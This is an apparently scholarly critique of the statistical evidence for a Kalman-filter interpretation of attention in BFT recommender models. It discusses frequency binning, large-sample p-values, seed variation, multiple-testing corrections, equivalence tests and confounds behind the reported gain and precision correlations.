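Parashar, Chagi and colleagues (2026), in *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models*, grouped about half a billion tokens into logarithmic frequency bins. Their models learn to fill in masked words, and the average confidence in the right answer was lower for rare tokens. The researchers also divided the data by how much of the text was masked, and found that rare tokens were fairly easy to recover when most of the text was visible but were the hardest once more than about half was masked. A BFT researcher could likewise divide the occurrences by position,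 in case the gain depends on frequency only in short histories.

Binning also hides how uncertain each item's average is. If an item's gain varies between occurrences with a standard deviation of 0.15, its average over five occurrences has a standard error of 0.15/√5, or 0.067, which is nearly as large as the difference Long and colleagues found between rare and popular items. With 350 occurrences, the standard error is 0.008. Rare items will therefore be overrepresented at both ends of a ranking by gain, partly by chance. A simple check is to split each item's occurrences at random into two halves and see whether their averages agree.

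Averaging 3,000 of these rare items reduces the error to about 0.001, so a plot of bin averages looks much smoother than the individual items. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found a similar contrast in training, where the average error falls smoothly but the error on a single token tends to drop in one sudden step.

### What counts as frequency

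An item's frequency could be its number of reviews in the whole data set, its number of reviews in the training part, or the number of training examples that include it. These counts can differ considerably. Holding back two reviews per user for validation and testing leaves about 225,000 of the 296,337 Sports reviews and reduces the average from 16 reviews per item to 12. If the software cuts each history into overlapping training examples, early purchases count several times. If the choice of count doesn't change the order of the items, a Spearman correlation stays the same, but the bins may still change.

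The Sports groups show why a paper needs to define the term. Their published sizes and mean frequencies imply more than eight times as many reviews as the data set contains. Overlapping training examples might explain the higher total, but not why the rarest group supplies 76% of the test cases. If the groups were equal in size, that group would account for about 2% of all occurrences and should supply a similar share of the test cases.

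The paper does not explain the difference, but its numbers allow a rough estimate of the groups' real sizes. If each group's share of the reviews matches its share of the test cases, dividing its number of reviews by its mean frequency gives group sizes of about 17,600, 585, 149, 48 and 27 items. These add up to roughly 18,400, close to the 18,357 in the catalogue. If this estimate is right, the "rarest fifth" is about 96% of the catalogue and the "most popular fifth" is a few dozen items.

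The internal measurement has the same uncertainty because Long and colleagues plotted the gain and prior precision as averages for frequency bins without stating how many items each bin held. The gain of 0.85 for popular items could be an average over thousands of products or very few.

### Which networks have gains and precisions to record

Most networks have no variable that their designers call a precision. BFT is one exception, and Shaj, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Linear Attention*, describe another. Their layer reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a running estimate with its own precision. At each token it computes:

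λ̂ = λ_old / (a² + p × λ_old)

λobs = k² × Λ

K = λobs / (λ̂ + λobs)

λ_old is the precision after the previous token, a is the rate at which the old estimate decays, and p is the process noise. The network computes k and Λ from the current token, while a and p stay fixed after training. A researcher can therefore record all three terms of the gain. Unlike BFT, this layer learns how much confidence to give each token and does not derive it from the scatter of the values.

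Shaj and colleagues recorded the variance, the inverse of the precision, during a task that required the network to copy certain tokens from a longer sequence. The variance generally fell as the network read more of the sequence, but rose sharply at the tokens to be copied. They use it to diagnose how the layer filters information and do not claim that it is a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

A quantity called a precision may still be the wrong one to compare with frequency. *Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2025) gives each pair of tokens a precision that depends only on the distance between them and on a few numbers learned for each head. This precision can vary with item frequency only if rare items tend to sit at different distances from their neighbours than common ones do. A separate weight, which falls when two tokens' contents disagree, could depend on frequency in a more interesting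 way.

In other networks the precision is only implicit. *Gated KalmaNet* (Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) presents a layer that tracks precision as a full matrix, because errors in different parts of the state can be related. The layer solves a system of equations to get the effect of the Kalman gain, without storing the gain as a number. Peng and colleagues released 8- and 32-billion-parameter language models with this layer, but a researcher would have to reconstruct the matrix at each token to read a precision from it.

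Ordinary learned gates are much more common. For example, Gated DeltaNet, a layer that keeps a fixed-size memory, has a gate that works as a gain. According to *SWGDN* (2026), the layer first multiplies its memory by a decay α, then predicts the current token's value from what remains and corrects the memory by a fraction β of the error. β has the same role as K in the textbook Kalman update, but the network computes it directly from the token rather than from precisions.

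Later versions divide these gates more finely, as *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) summarises:

| Layer | Decay | Erase gate | Write gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | One number | One number | Same as erase gate |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One per key channel | One number | Same as erase gate |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | One per key channel | One per key channel | One per value channel |

Gated DeltaNet-2 can erase old content strongly while writing little new content, so no single number is the gain. A researcher has to record the erase gate and the write gate and test them separately.

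Decay is easier to interpret as a half-life, the number of tokens after which half of a stored value remains. *Forget Faster, Think Shorter* (2026) calculates that a constant decay of 0.99 gives a half-life of about 69 tokens. The true half-life can be shorter because the erase step also removes stored content. Successive decays multiply, so the researcher should also average their logarithms here. None of these gates gives a precision, so a researcher would have to estimate it from the hidden states.

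## Correlation strength, sample size and the p-value

For the Sports model, Long and colleagues report rank correlations with item frequency of 0.126 for the average gain and −0.082 for the prior precision. They describe the sizes as "moderate" and the p-values as "extremely significant". The p-values are small more because there are many items than because either correlation is strong.

### From the correlation to the p-value

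The usual test converts the correlation into a t statistic, which is roughly the correlation divided by the variation that chance alone would produce:

t = ρ × √((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²))

Here n is the number of items, 18,357. For the gain, the square root in the formula for t is 136.6, and multiplying it by the correlation of 0.126 gives t = 17.2. The same steps give t = −11.1 for the prior precision. In a sample this large, any t beyond about 2 in either direction has a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is just under 10^-65 for the gain and about 10^-28 for the prior precision. Anyone who knows the two correlations and the number of items can therefore calculate the published p-values without seeing the network.

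The same correlation of 0.126 looks very different in smaller catalogues:

| Items | t | p-value | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.21 | −0.07 to 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| 18,357 | 17.2 | Below 10^-65 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

With 18,357 items, even a very weak correlation can pass the test. The formula gives a p-value below 0.05 for any correlation beyond about 0.0145 in either direction, and a correlation of that size accounts for only 0.02% of the variance in ranks.

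The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *Any P-Value Distinguishable from Zero is Insufficiently Informative* (2015) that, unless the true effect is exactly zero, the p-value shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, usually exponentially. At a correlation of 0.126, each further 1,000 items divides the p-value by roughly 3,000. A tiny p-value therefore shows there were enough data to detect the effect, and Shalizi warns against using it as a measure of importance.

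The mistake is common when samples are large. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) surveyed large-sample studies of information systems and found that many used only a low p-value and the sign of a coefficient to support their hypotheses. Long and colleagues do better because they also publish the correlations, but they still present the significance of the two correlations as confirmation of the mechanism.

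The p-value also tests the result against the assumption that the two rankings are unrelated, which was never likely because the network starts with each item's frequency rank. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a more demanding test, which compares the result with one from the same network with its parameters randomized.

### How strong the two correlations are

The square of a rank correlation is the share of the variance in one ranking that a linear fit on the other accounts for. Frequency accounts for about 1.6% of the variance in the gain ranks and 0.7% in the prior-precision ranks.

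If we draw two items at random, the more frequent one has the higher gain about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This calculation assumes that frequency and gain, after suitable rescaling, follow a joint normal distribution without ties. The Spearman correlation of 0.126 then corresponds to an ordinary correlation of r = 2 × sin(π × 0.126 / 6), or 0.132, and the probability is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The rarer item has the higher prior precision about 53% of the time.

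Researchers usually calculate a 95% confidence interval for a correlation with Fisher's transformation, atanh(ρ) = ½ × ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which makes the error roughly the same size whatever the correlation. They add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3) from the transformed value, then convert both limits back to correlations. The interval runs from 0.112 to 0.140 for the gain's correlation and from −0.096 to −0.068 for the prior precision's.

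These narrow intervals assume that the items are independent draws from a larger population. The items are the entire catalogue, so the larger population is an imaginary one of similar products. The items are also not independent, because those that the same people buy appear in the same histories and share much of their context. If this dependence left the equivalent of 2,000 independent items, the correlation would stay at 0.126, but the interval would widen to about 0.08 to 0.17 and the p-value would rise from 10^-65 to about 10^-8.

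The underlying correlation may be stronger than the observed one, because an item's average gain is noisy when it rests on a few occurrences, and noise weakens a correlation. The observed value is roughly the underlying one multiplied by √R, where R is the share of the variance between item averages that comes from real differences between items. If half of that variance were noise, the underlying correlation would be about 0.18, but noise would have to make up 94% of the variance for the underlying correlation to be 0.5. Splitting each item's occurrences into random halves, as suggested in the previous section, would give an estimate of R.

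### What averaging in bins hides

The bin averages that Long and colleagues plot can make a weak relation look almost perfect. If the gain rises in a straight line with frequency rank and the scatter is independent from item to item, the correlation between bin averages is approximately

ρ_bins = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/m)

where m is the number of items per bin. With ρ = 0.126 and equal-count bins, this gives:

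| Bins | Items per bin | Correlation between bin averages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 92 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 918 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 3,671 | 0.99 |

The network is the same in all of these rows. Frequency accounts for less than 2% of the variance in ranks, but a reader who sees 20 points close to a rising line could easily conclude that it largely determines the gain.

The published average gain is 0.77 for rare items and 0.85 for popular ones. This difference seems substantial, yet the correlation is only 0.126. There are at least two possible explanations, and they imply very different networks.

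One possibility is that gain rises slightly with popularity across the whole catalogue, with a lot of scatter. For a correlation of 0.126 to produce a gap of 0.08 between the popular and rare ends, individual gains would need a standard deviation of about 0.2. The two groups would then overlap heavily, and an item from the popular end would have a higher gain than one from the rare end only about 61% of the time.

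The other is a sharp difference that involves few items. By the estimate in the previous section, the "rarest fifth" contains about 17,600 items and the other four groups together contain about 800. Suppose each of those 800 had a higher gain than all of the 17,600, and frequency made no difference within either set. The Spearman correlation would be 3 × f × (1 − f), where f is the smaller set's share of the catalogue. With f = 0.044, that is 0.126, the same as the published value. The match is partly luck, because the group sizes are rough estimates. But a low correlation doesn't have to mean a weak effect on every item. In this case the finding would concern only about 800 bestsellers, and frequency would be unrelated to gain among the other 96% of products.

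A scatter plot with one faint point per item and frequency on a logarithmic axis would distinguish the two networks. The first would produce a broad cloud with a slight tilt, and the second a flat band that steps up at the right-hand end. If 18,357 points are too many to read, the researcher can mark the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles in each bin.

### One network or twenty

The correlation was computed from 18,357 items that all passed through the same trained network. Using more items would describe that network more precisely, but it would not show whether another BFT, trained on the same data from a different random seed, would have the same pattern.

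In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish claims about a single trained model from claims about the procedure that produced it. Researchers had published hundreds of findings about the language model BERT, mostly from one released copy. To find out which findings would hold more generally, the team trained 25 new copies that differed only in their initial parameters and the order of their training data. Training each copy took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips.

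*Phantom Gains* shows how misleading one run can be. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines methods by which language models train on their own answers, and compares the problems a model learns to solve with those it loses the ability to solve. For a method based on majority voting, the results on the same 175 problems were:

| Seed | Problems learned | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 11 |
| 1 | 19 | 29 |
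| 2 | 18 | 24 |

A researcher who stopped after the first run would have reported an improvement, and testing that model on more problems would not have revealed the reversal. The researchers reported the spread of results instead of a pooled p-value because they had only three seeds.

The claim about BFT concerns what the design does when trained, so testing it takes several training runs. Long and colleagues used 20 pairs of networks to measure recommendation accuracy, but they report the gain and the prior precision for only one trained model. If they saved the other 19, someone could record the gains in all of them without further training.

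The simplest test then counts signs. If the correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative in each run, the probability that all 20 runs would agree in sign would be 2 × (1/2)^20, or about 2 in a million. This p-value is much larger than 10^-65, but it is evidence about the design. Six runs that agree give a p-value of 0.03, five give 0.06, and a single run gives 1.

The correlation can have the same sign across runs but vary in size, so the researcher should also report its average and spread. If it averaged 0.12 over 20 runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, the 95% interval for the average would be about 0.07 to 0.17, several times wider than the interval calculated from the items of one network.

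Sellam and colleagues combine both sources of uncertainty in the Multi-Bootstrap. For BFT, a researcher would draw 20 runs at random from the 20 available, allowing repeats, and draw 18,357 items in the same way. They would then average the correlation over the chosen runs and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Sellam and colleagues prove that the method works for measures that average a score over test examples, and conjecture that it extends to many others. A rank correlation is not such an average, so using the method for one would rely on the conjecture.

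### Testing many layers, heads and bins

A researcher who stores K, λ̂ and λobs has 384 quantities to correlate with frequency. If none of them were related to frequency, about 19 would still reach p < 0.05 by chance, and reporting only those would be misleading.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/384, or 0.00013. The stricter threshold makes little difference when the researcher counts items in a single network, because a correlation of only 0.028 would meet it. Both published correlations pass easily. The correction reduces chance findings but doesn't screen out real correlations that are tiny. It matters much more when the researcher counts runs instead of items, because 14 runs would have to agree in sign to meet the same threshold.

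*ICON decomposition* (2026), which looks for shortcuts that neural networks rely on, applies the Bonferroni correction to overlapping data. The researchers divided their participants into five folds and ran a separate analysis for each, but the folds reuse the same people, so pooling the five p-values would have counted those people more than once. They therefore call an effect significant only if the largest of the five p-values is below the corrected threshold, which is 0.05/6 in one set of tests and 0.05/8 in another. They also state what n means in each analysis, which would be useful in any paper that counts items in one analysis and occurrences or training runs in another.

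Bonferroni can be too strict when a researcher expects many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with q/m, the second with 2q/m and so on, where m is the number of tests and q is the tolerated rate. Every result up to the last p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding. For example, with q = 0.05 and p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.02, 0.035 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results count as findings, whereas Bonferroni would accept only the first.

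Choices about the analysis also multiply the possibilities. A researcher could define frequency in three ways, draw the bins in three ways, and use either layer. Long and colleagues report values for Layer 2 but say only that Layer 1 shows the same pattern. The remedy is to repeat the analysis under the alternatives and publish all the results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), which studies how fine-tuning changes a language model's internal features, does this. Its main analysis keeps the 10,000 strongest connections between features, an arbitrary number, so the researchers also tried 2,000 and 5,000. In each case, the effect of fine-tuning differed from the variation between seeds by about 15 to 20 standard deviations.

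### A paper that reports more of this

Tongxi Wang's *FBS* (2026) describes a modified 4-billion-parameter language model whose internal measurements contrast usefully with the BFT appendix. One added component sets how many tokens ahead to preview, and another controls whether the current token skips a layer. Under this design, previews should be longer where the text is predictable. Wang tested this by correlating preview length with surprisal, which is higher when the model gave the token a lower probability.

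Over about 1.5 million tokens from 11,700 test questions, the rank correlation between surprisal and preview length was −0.49, so surprisal accounts for about 24% of the variance in the ranks of preview length. The 95% interval, from −0.50 to −0.48, comes from resampling whole questions, which is the right choice because tokens within one answer resemble each other. Treating the tokens as independent would have made the interval several times narrower. Wang reports correlations from −0.40 to −0.55 across eight tasks, and an overall correlation of −0.44 after controlling for position and task. Wang corrects for multiple tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at q = 0.05. All the p-values are below 10^-12, so they can't be used to distinguish the stronger correlations from the weaker ones.

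For layer skipping, Wang sorted the decisions into fifths by how much the layer changes the hidden state. The skip rate falls steadily from 62.1% in the fifth with the smallest changes to 17.8% in the fifth with the largest. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.33 across individual decisions, so single decisions follow this trend only loosely.

A skipped layer leaves the state unchanged, so by this definition its measured change would be zero, and the correlation would be negative whichever layers the model skipped. Since even the top fifth contains skipped layers, Wang must have measured the change with those layers running, but the paper doesn't explain how.

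The intervals come from resampling questions while keeping the trained model fixed, so they describe only one network, as in the BFT appendix. The main benchmark tables are not corrected for multiple tests. An appendix still contains an instruction to fill in the final settings, and some of them are blank in the table beside it. This is a reason to treat the numbers with caution until someone reproduces them.

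### Setting a smallest effect of interest

To judge whether a correlation of 0.126 is large enough to support the mechanism, the researcher has to decide in advance the smallest correlation that would count as support. Neither a confidence interval nor a correction for multiple tests sets that threshold. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, calls it the smallest effect size of interest and argues that a theory cannot be falsified unless its proponents specify one. Otherwise they can always say that the effect exists but is smaller than the study could detect.

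An equivalence test then reverses the usual question. It asks whether the data rule out effects as large as the chosen bound, b, in either direction. For a correlation, each of its two one-sided tests calculates

Z = (atanh(ρ) − atanh(b)) × √(n − 3)

once with the upper bound and once with the lower. If the correlation is significantly below the upper bound and significantly above the lower one, the researcher treats it as practically equivalent to zero.

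A result can be significantly different from zero and equivalent to it at the same time, and this happens in the BFT data. Lakens lists 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 as conventional benchmarks for small, medium and large correlations. With bounds of ±0.1, the prior-precision correlation of −0.082 is significantly weaker than the bound (Z = 2.5, one-sided p = 0.007). The gain correlation of 0.126 is significantly stronger (Z = 3.6). Wider bounds of ±0.15, which the researchers in *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* registered before their study, would make both equivalent to zero:

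| Correlation | Compared with zero | Bounds of ±0.1 | Bounds of ±0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain, 0.126 | Different | Stronger than the bound | Equivalent to zero |
| Prior precision, −0.082 | Different | Equivalent to zero | Equivalent to zero |

The conclusion about the gain depends on whether the bound is 0.1 or 0.15, so a researcher who set the bound after seeing the result could pick the conclusion. The Z values are approximate because these calculations treat the items as independent and apply a formula for ordinary correlations to rank correlations. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* also warns that the test's error rate differs from the intended one when both the sample and the bounds are small. This is not a problem with 18,357 items, but it would be with a group of a few dozen bestsellers.

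Lakens recommends conventional benchmarks only when nothing better is available, and prefers bounds in meaningful units that follow from a theory or from costs and benefits. A gain has such units, since a layer with a gain of 0.77 instead of 0.85 adds about 9% less of the same attention output. Finding out whether 9% is enough to improve recommendations requires changing the gain in the network and counting hits.

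### Frequency as one of several drivers

Long and colleagues answer the complaint that the correlations are weak by writing that frequency is "one of several factors" behind the gain and the prior precision, along with the make-up of the context at each position. This is reasonable as far as it goes, because frequency enters the calculation directly only through the starting precision. A rare item in a consistent context could well have a higher gain than a popular one in a chaotic context.

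The reply, though, would fit a correlation of 0.03 as well as 0.13, because other factors can always account for the rest. To make it testable, the designers would have to predict the strength of each link. If frequency affects the gain only through the scatter of the attended values, S, then in a simple linear chain the overall correlation is the product of the correlations for the two links. If scatter had a correlation of −0.8 with the gain, the correlation between frequency and scatter should be about −0.16 to give an overall correlation of 0.13. A value near zero would mean that frequency affects the gain by some other route.

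Another test uses repeated occurrences of the same item. The item's frequency is constant, so differences in gain must come from the context or the position. If these are the main influences on gain, an item's gain should vary more between its own occurrences than average gains vary between items. The researcher can calculate both variances from the stored values without using frequency.

If frequency has as little to do with the gain as the reply implies, many rare items must have high gains and many popular items low ones. If a low gain is what helps, BFT should improve recommendations for those popular items and do little for the rare items with high gains. Grouping the test cases by gain instead of frequency, and comparing BFT with SASRec in each group, would show whether the improvement is larger where the gain is lower. The comparison would still have to control for position and other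 factors that affect the gain, but it could provide evidence against the designers' explanation.

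## Checking the explanation against the recorded values

The prior-precision correlation is small, and its sign is surprising. According to Long and colleagues, rare items enter the network with lower precision than popular ones. By Layer 2 of the Sports model, rare items have the higher precision, about 16 compared with 10 for popular items. Long and colleagues offer an explanation for this reversal, and their published figures are enough to check parts of it.

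### The explanation for the reversal

Rare items appear in few histories, and Long and colleagues write that the items around them tend to be rare too. They expect attention to average over widely differing values in such a context, which gives a low observation precision. That keeps the gain small and adds little to the item's precision, so the posterior precision stays "conservative". Popular items have more consistent contexts, which raise their posterior precision more. After the feed-forward layer, however, the rare items have the higher precision.

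If the precisions reverse in this way, the lower gain at Layer 2 makes sense, because a layer with a higher prior precision should add less of a new signal to its current state. Two steps are doubtful: that rare items have a low observation precision, and that a lower posterior precision at Layer 1 leads to a higher prior precision at Layer 2.

### How much of the gap comes from each precision

The relation used earlier for averaging, ln(K / (1 − K)) = ln λobs − ln λ̂, also shows how much each precision contributes to the difference in gain. Its left side is the log-odds of the gain, so the gap in log-odds between popular and rare items is the sum of a part from the observation precision and a part from the prior precision. With the published averages, the split is:

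| | Rare | Popular | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the gain (K = 0.77 and 0.85) | 1.208 | 1.735 | 0.526 (total) |
| Prior precision, λ̂ | 16 | 10 | 0.470 |
| Implied observation precision, λobs | 53.6 | 56.7 | 0.056 |

The prior precision accounts for about 89% of the gap in gain between rare and popular items. The implied observation precisions are nearly equal, although the explanation assumes a low value for rare items. If rare items had the popular items' observation precision but kept their own prior precision, their gain would rise only from 0.77 to 0.78. If only their prior precision changed to match the popular items', their gain would rise to 0.84.

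This result counts most directly against the claim that rare items have a low gain at Layer 2 because their context is noisy there. It is weaker evidence about Layer 1, where the explanation needs the noise to produce the reversal. The context could be noisy at Layer 1 and much less so at Layer 2, since a round of attention may make the values more alike, but Long and colleagues would have to show that.

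The published figures are also rounded, so the popular items' observation precision could be anywhere from 9% lower to 23% higher than the rare items', and it could account for up to about a third of the gap. A more serious limitation is that the figures are ordinary averages, not averages of logarithms, so the 89% is a rough estimate.

The two correlations suggest that observation precision plays a larger role. If it were the same for every item, ranking the items by gain would reverse their ranking by prior precision, and the correlation between frequency and gain would be about 0.082. The actual correlation is 0.126. Differences in observation precision unrelated to frequency or the prior would normally weaken the correlation, so the most likely reason it is stronger is that observation precision rises somewhat with frequency, as the explanation requires.

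### A higher posterior should give a higher prior

The explanation has a more basic problem at the step from Layer 1 to Layer 2, where the feed-forward layer turns a posterior precision λ′ into the next layer's prior precision, λ″ = 1 / ((1 + J)² / λ′ + Q). Q is the same for every item, so if J is too, a larger λ′ always gives a larger λ″. For example, with J = 0.5 and Q = 0.02, a λ′ of 40 becomes 13.1 and a λ′ of 80 becomes 20.8. Raising the popular items' posterior precision would then raise their precision at Layer 2, the opposite of what Long and colleagues recorded.

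The explanation can still work if the feed-forward layer amplifies errors more for popular items, that is, if J is larger for them. If both groups had the same posterior precision and there were no process noise, 1 + J would have to be about 26% larger for popular items to give them a precision of 10 instead of 16. If popular items had twice the posterior precision and the process noise Q were 0.02, it would have to be about 94% larger. Long and colleagues do not report J for either group.

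Their own worked example makes this repair somewhat awkward. In it, a state has two features, and the feed-forward layer reshapes only one. That feature's J is large, so its precision drops and the next layer gives it a higher gain. If items behaved like features, the items that the feed-forward layer reshapes most would have the higher gain at the next layer. Yet Long and colleagues say that the feed-forward layer contributes more for rare items, which have the lower gain. Both statements can be true, because J measures the response to small changes in the input, not the size of the output. The layer could add a large correction to a rare item's state while responding little to small changes in it. But this is an extra assumption, and testing it would require measuring both quantities.

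The repair may not be available, because all items may have shared BFT's default running average of J when the researchers recorded the precisions. In that case, J could not differ between rare and popular items. Rare items would then need a higher posterior precision at Layer 1, unless popular items' posterior precisions varied so much more that averaging reversed the order. Posterior precision is the sum of starting precision and observation precision, so if rare items start lower, their observation precision at Layer 1 would have to be higher, which contradicts the explanation.

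Rare items could have a higher observation precision even in a noisier context, because in the formula precision increases with the number of positions averaged. *BiCoRec* (2025), a recommender designed for users whose tastes change, builds on an analysis in which niche items become more common relative to popular ones at later positions in users' histories. Suppose a popular item is fourth in a history and a rare item is eighth, with attention weights equal within each history. If the scatter is 0.05 for the popular item and 0.08 for the rare one, the rare item still has the higher observation precision, at about 81 compared with 62.

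### The remark about Layer 1

Long and colleagues add that "the same qualitative pattern" holds at Layer 1, but they do not show the values. That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. The prior precision at Layer 1 is the starting precision, which they say is lower for rare items, but it must be higher for rare items if the whole pattern holds there.

Training could have reversed the initial order of the precisions, so that rare items enter the network with the higher precision. The starting precisions are adjustable, and BFT's default settings multiply the learning rate for its precision parameters by 100, so they can move far from their initial values. If the order did reverse, a noisy context would not be needed to explain why rare items still have the higher precision at Layer 2.

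Alternatively, the remark may refer only to the gain. That would be much better evidence for the noisy context, because a rare item's low starting precision raises its gain. If the starting precisions are 0.69 for rare items and 1.69 for popular ones, and the gains are the same as at Layer 2, the observation precisions would have to be about 2.3 and 9.6, a fourfold difference.

A plot of starting precision against frequency would show which reading is possible. The trained model stores these values with its other parameters, so the plot doesn't require running the network.

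### Measurements that would settle the matter

The program already calculates most of the missing quantities as intermediate results. The table lists what a researcher should record and what the repaired explanation predicts.

| Quantity | Where | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting precision after training | Before Layer 1 | Lower for rare items |
| Scatter S, compared at the same position | Layer 1 | Higher for rare items |
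| Observation precision λobs | Layer 1 | Lower for rare items |
| Posterior precision λ′ | After Layer 1's attention | Lower for rare items |
| J as the program used it, and J computed for each input | Layer 1's feed-forward layer | Larger for popular items |
| ln λobs and ln λ̂, averaged over occurrences | Layer 2 | Prior accounts for much of the gap in gain |

With these values, the researcher can also calculate how much each quantity contributes to the reversal. Suppose Q is 0.02, a rare item has a posterior of 50 and a J of 0.46, and a popular item has a posterior of 60 and a J of 1.19. The rule then gives priors of 16 and 10 at Layer 2, which match the published averages. Swapping the two J values would give priors of about 8.6 for the rare item and 18 for the popular one. In this invented case, the difference in J produces the whole reversal, and the difference in posteriors makes it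 smaller.

### When a revised explanation is legitimate

Openly revising an explanation after a surprising result is a normal part of science. In *HARKing* (1998), short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", the psychologist Norbert Kerr objected to presenting a hypothesis based on the results as if it had come before them. Long and colleagues do not hide the surprise, but they put their explanation in an appendix headed "Mechanism confirmation", which overstates the support for it.

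*On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes exploratory research, which may produce hypotheses, from confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses specified in advance. The test should use different data from those that suggested the hypothesis. The paper classes the first evaluation of a method, in the paper that introduces it, as exploratory. The BFT measurement fits that description, so it is exploratory even though its p-values are small.

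Kerr worried that researchers would build theories to explain chance results. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) points out that Kerr accepted this can also happen when researchers theorize openly after seeing the results, but thought it less harmful because readers can see that the hypothesis depends on the result. In the BFT data, chance differences between items are unlikely to have caused the reversed sign, but another random seed might give popular items the higher prior precision, in which case there would be no general reversal to explain.

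Not everyone agrees that it matters whether a hypothesis came before the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes thought hypotheses proposed in advance seem stronger because they usually have some other support. The philosopher Colin Howson gave a simple example of data supporting a hypothesis built to fit them. If someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and then estimates the share of black tickets from the draws, the draws support the estimate well.

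Howson's example works because we already know how the draws behave and have only one number left to estimate. Part of the BFT explanation is similar, because the program calculates the Layer 2 prior by a known rule. Recording λ′, J and Q would therefore show how the order reversed, even though the researchers thought of the explanation afterwards. The rule does not explain why J should differ between items or show whether the difference improves recommendations, so those parts of the explanation need predictions that could fail.

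Philosophers call a revision ad hoc if its only purpose is to rescue a theory from an awkward result. Karl Popper asked whether anyone could check the new hypothesis independently. A larger J for popular items passes this test because a researcher can measure it. Elie Zahar also called a hypothesis ad hoc, in a weaker sense, if none of its new predictions had yet succeeded. The BFT explanation is currently ad hoc in this sense. Imre Lakatos judged a series of revisions by whether each predicted a new fact and whether researchers then found it.

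*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies such standards to research on the insides of neural networks. It describes a test from the philosopher Samuel Schindler, under which an added hypothesis is ad hoc if it explains the awkward data but neither the original theory nor background knowledge supports it. This test does not yet apply to the published BFT explanation, which doesn't explain the reversal without a difference in J. Adding that difference would explain the reversal, but Long and colleagues have given no reason to expect J to be larger for popular items.

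Ayonrinde and Jaburi also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would let them fit contrary data. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter is easy to vary, since a different goddess with a different grief would explain winter equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is hard to vary, and it also correctly implies that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. The BFT account is closer to the myth in this respect, because if rare items had kept the lower precision at Layer 2, their low starting precision would have explained that just as easily.

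*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) is an example of how to handle an unexpected result. Sion tested whether a language model's internal values contain information about paths the model could have chosen but did not. A decoder trained on those values scored 2.0% on the preregistered test, while a comparison method that saw only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. Sion reported the failure and labelled the follow-up analyses exploratory. One of them showed that identifying the chosen option could reveal the unchosen one by elimination, so Sion redesigned the task. Simulations then showed that the planned success threshold of 25% was too low, because guessing strategies with no information could reach 50%. Sion changed the threshold before recording the new data, and the decoder's score of 52.1% was not significantly above chance.

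Long and colleagues could treat their reversal the same way. Their predictions for BERT4Rec and HSTU are a good start, but they repeat the pattern already found in SASRec and do not test the proposed cause. A better prediction would compare different occurrences of the same item, which all start with the same precision. The published explanation implies that a noisier context at Layer 1 should raise the prior precision at Layer 2. BFT's update rule implies that a noisier context should lower it if J is constant and attention averages over the same number of positions. The researchers could specify the expected direction and size of the change in advance, then test them in networks trained from new random seeds.

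## Other causes of a link between frequency and gain

Even if new training runs reproduced the lower gain for rare items, the noise in those items' contexts might not be the cause. Rare items may also appear at different positions in users' histories, receive fewer updates in training, and have different embeddings, the learned lists of numbers that represent items or tokens. Any of these differences could be a confound, a factor that links frequency to gain without the proposed mechanism.

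### Frequency supplied by design

The BFT receives each item's popularity as an input. In the version that Long and colleagues used for their experiments, the starting precision of an item is

τ = a × b + softplus(m)

Here b is the item's rank by number of interactions, scaled from 0 for the rarest to 1 for the most popular. Training adjusts the multiplier a but not b. A small network calculates m from the item's embedding, and the softplus function makes the result positive. Before training, m is 0 for every item, so starting precision differs between items only because of their frequency ranks.

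These ranks also affect the attention weights, because each layer multiplies a position's weight by its average precision. Suppose eight items would otherwise get equal attention weights, but four have a precision of 0.69 and four have 1.69. The effective sample size falls from 8 to 6.8. If the values have a variance of 0.1, this lowers the observation precision by about 12%. In a history where all the items are equally popular, the common factor cancels, so the effect disappears. A difference in gain that appears only in mixed histories would therefore point to this cause.

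Two equally frequent items always have the same supplied rank, so separating the effect of rank from that of frequency requires retraining the network without the rank input rather than statistical adjustment. A simpler check is to read the value of *a* from the trained network, since a value near zero would mean that training had effectively removed the input's influence. The language-model version of BFT gives every token the same *b*, so a correlation between token frequency and gain in that model could not come from supplied ranks. However, the model's low cap on precision might hide such a correlation.

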